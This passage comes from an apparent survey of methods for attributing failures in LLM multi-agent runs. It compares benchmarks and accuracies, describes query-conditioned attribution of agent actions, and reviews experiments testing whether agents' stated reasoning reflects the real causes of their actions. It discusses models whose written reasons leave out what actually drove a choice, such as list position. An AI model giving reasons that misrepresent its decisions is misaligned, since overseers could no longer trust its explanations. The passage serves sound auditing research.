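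Shah gives the best accuracy at finding this step as about 14 per cent, but that figure comes from the original benchmark and is now well out of date. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.0 per cent on the automatically designed teams and 32.8 per cent on the hand-designed one. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.4 and 33.3 per cent on almost the same logs. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method found the exact step.

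| Method | Automatically designed teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Language model reads the whole log at once | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna judges one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Method of Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| Method of Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.8 |

A random guess beat the early results on the automatically designed teams. The two newest methods are tied on the hand-designed team, where their results differ by less than one log. Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, and Liao and colleagues' method named the correct agent in 67 and 74 per cent of the logs.

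Liao and colleagues' method starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier steps that supplied its information. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat the same attempt without progress. From these it selects up to four candidates, then asks a language model whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. They call this last stage counterfactual verification, but they don't rerun the agents, so the answer is the model's opinion. The method worked best with GPT-4o, while with three newer models its accuracy on the automatically designed teams was only about 40 per cent.

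Jin and colleagues instead feed the log to a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and record its internal activity at each step. They train a second network on about 2,500 runs from outside the benchmark to recognise the activity that goes with faulty steps. The activity comes from the model reading the log, which may not be the model that acted.

The experts who labelled Who&When did not rerun the agents either, so 50 per cent accuracy means matching the experts' opinion in half of the cases. They labelled the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed, whereas Shah's point of commitment is the latest step where the same agent, if sampled again, might have succeeded. The two methods could therefore identify different steps even if both were applied without error.

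A high score on such benchmarks may not require much understanding of the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, on each benchmark it audited, a predictor that never compares steps could match or beat GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, whatever the log contains. On Who&When, naming the first step is right in 16.1 per cent of logs from the automatically designed teams and 1.7 per cent of logs from the hand-designed one, so that rule doesn't explain the newest results.

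Training on logs from a benchmark can raise scores on it a lot, though. Jin and colleagues' method reached 91.4 per cent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from it. The network may have learned what failures in that collection typically look like, which would help less with failures elsewhere.

### Asking a question before scoring

A step in an agent's history can explain one part of an action and be irrelevant to another. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy explains why the agent was allowed to cancel, and the customer's first message explains where the agent got the reservation number. A single ranking of the steps mixes these two explanations, so Liu and colleagues first state the question and then look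 for the *source*, the step where the relevant basis for the action first appears.

The benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy governed an action, where a value in it came from, which earlier failure led to it, and what caused an unsafe action. The runs come from two existing test environments, with GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-9B as the agent. A typical history has more than 20 steps, and the source is about five steps before the action.

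GPT-5.6 drafted the correct answers and people checked them. Two experienced reviewers then audited the sources independently. They agreed on 97.2 per cent of the 109 questions that both examined, but at least one of them flagged 246 questions, or 17.6 per cent of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues say that all the flags concerned plausible alternative sources rather than clear errors, and the reviewers settled each by discussion. The same method came first when the flagged questions were left out. But the reviewers were judging a draft, and people may accept a plausible answer that they would not have produced themselves.

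Liu and colleagues' own method doesn't use the agent's model. It gives a small language model the history and a choice between the actual action and an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. In Miller's terms, the alternative is the foil. The method then scores each token i by

wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

where aᵢ is the size of the gradient of the small model's preference with respect to that token, Rᵢ is the token's similarity to the words of the question, and τ sets how much the similarity counts. Adding up the scores within each step, with a correction for length, gives a ranking. Three small models do this separately. If they disagree about the top step, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

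The method found the right source for an average of 64.5 per cent of the questions in the main test, though results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that read the history and answered directly, found it for 60.4 per cent.

| Question | Method of Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
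| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What caused an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the method got the origin of a value wrong, it usually chose a later step that repeated the value. Neither the gradient nor the similarity indicates which mention came first.

Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the question. They kept the history and the action the same, changed the question, and measured the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct source. This average was 0.67 with the right question, 0.51 with a vague one, and 0.36 with a question about something else. It rose to 0.70 when the rankings for the question about something else were judged against that question's own correct answer.

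The component scores of Qian and colleagues did poorly on this benchmark. On three small models, they ranked the right source first in 26, 0.1 and 7 per cent of cases, compared with 45, 32 and 34 per cent for removing one step at a time. These results suggest that the gains depend heavily on which model calculates them. However, this isn't a fair test of the original method, which used the agent's own model, and neither method received the question.

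The benchmark tests whether a method can trace information through the visible text, which Liu and colleagues say differs from finding what caused the model's internal decision. Small models that behaved less like the agent sometimes found the sources better. A method that never uses the agent's model would give the same answer for any other agent that had produced the same history and action. Its answer therefore can't be evidence of how this agent decides, just as a saliency map can't be if it stays the same when the network is scrambled. An auditor can still use the answer to find which rule or message to check an action against.

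### Testing the reasons an agent gives

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and any of them will give a reason when asked. An experimenter can test the stated reason by changing the factor it mentions. Suppose the support agent writes that it is issuing a refund because the parcel is three weeks late. The experimenter changes the delay to one day in the tool's result, deletes the old reasoning, and reruns the agent 30 times. If the agent refunds the customer as often as before, the delay wasn't necessary for the refund.

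The delay may still have been enough by itself, just as the closed door was enough to block the robot's trip, if the memory of high scores would also have produced the refund. The experimenter therefore also has to change the factors the agent left out, both separately and together with the one it cited.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models with experiments of this kind. In one case, a model picked the cartoon series *Phineas and Ferb* from a list, and the series' position mattered more than its fame. The model picked it in all 30 responses when it came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. The example appears in a discussion of reasoning that misrepresents the causes of an answer. Earlier tests mostly planted a hint in the question and checked whether the reasoning mentioned using it, whereas here the influence was already present in an ordinary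 list. The experiment concerns a single answer, but agents also read lists when they choose among search results or suppliers.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changes an agent's reasoning instead of the facts. It studies agents that decide which log files to move, using pairs of histories that differ only in whether one file is locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the file when it was locked, and moved it when it was unlocked in 45 of 114 pairs with Qwen3-8B and 41 of 104 with Qwen3.5-9B. The experimenters then swapped the reasoning within each pair, and the agents followed it even when it contradicted the history. With the reasoning fixed, changing the lock in the history changed whether the agents moved the file in at most two pairs.

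The written reasoning therefore affected what these agents did, at least for two fairly small models and one kind of task. But reasoning can determine an action without revealing what shaped the reasoning. For example, seeing a series first in a list might lead a model to write that it is the most famous, and then choose it for that reason. Replacing the reasoning or reordering the list would change the choice, but the stated reason would leave out the list's order.

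*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a finer version of the swap, which replaces a single reasoning step with one that contradicts it and lets the agent continue. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have noticed the contradiction and corrected it. An experimenter has to read the new reasoning to tell which happened.
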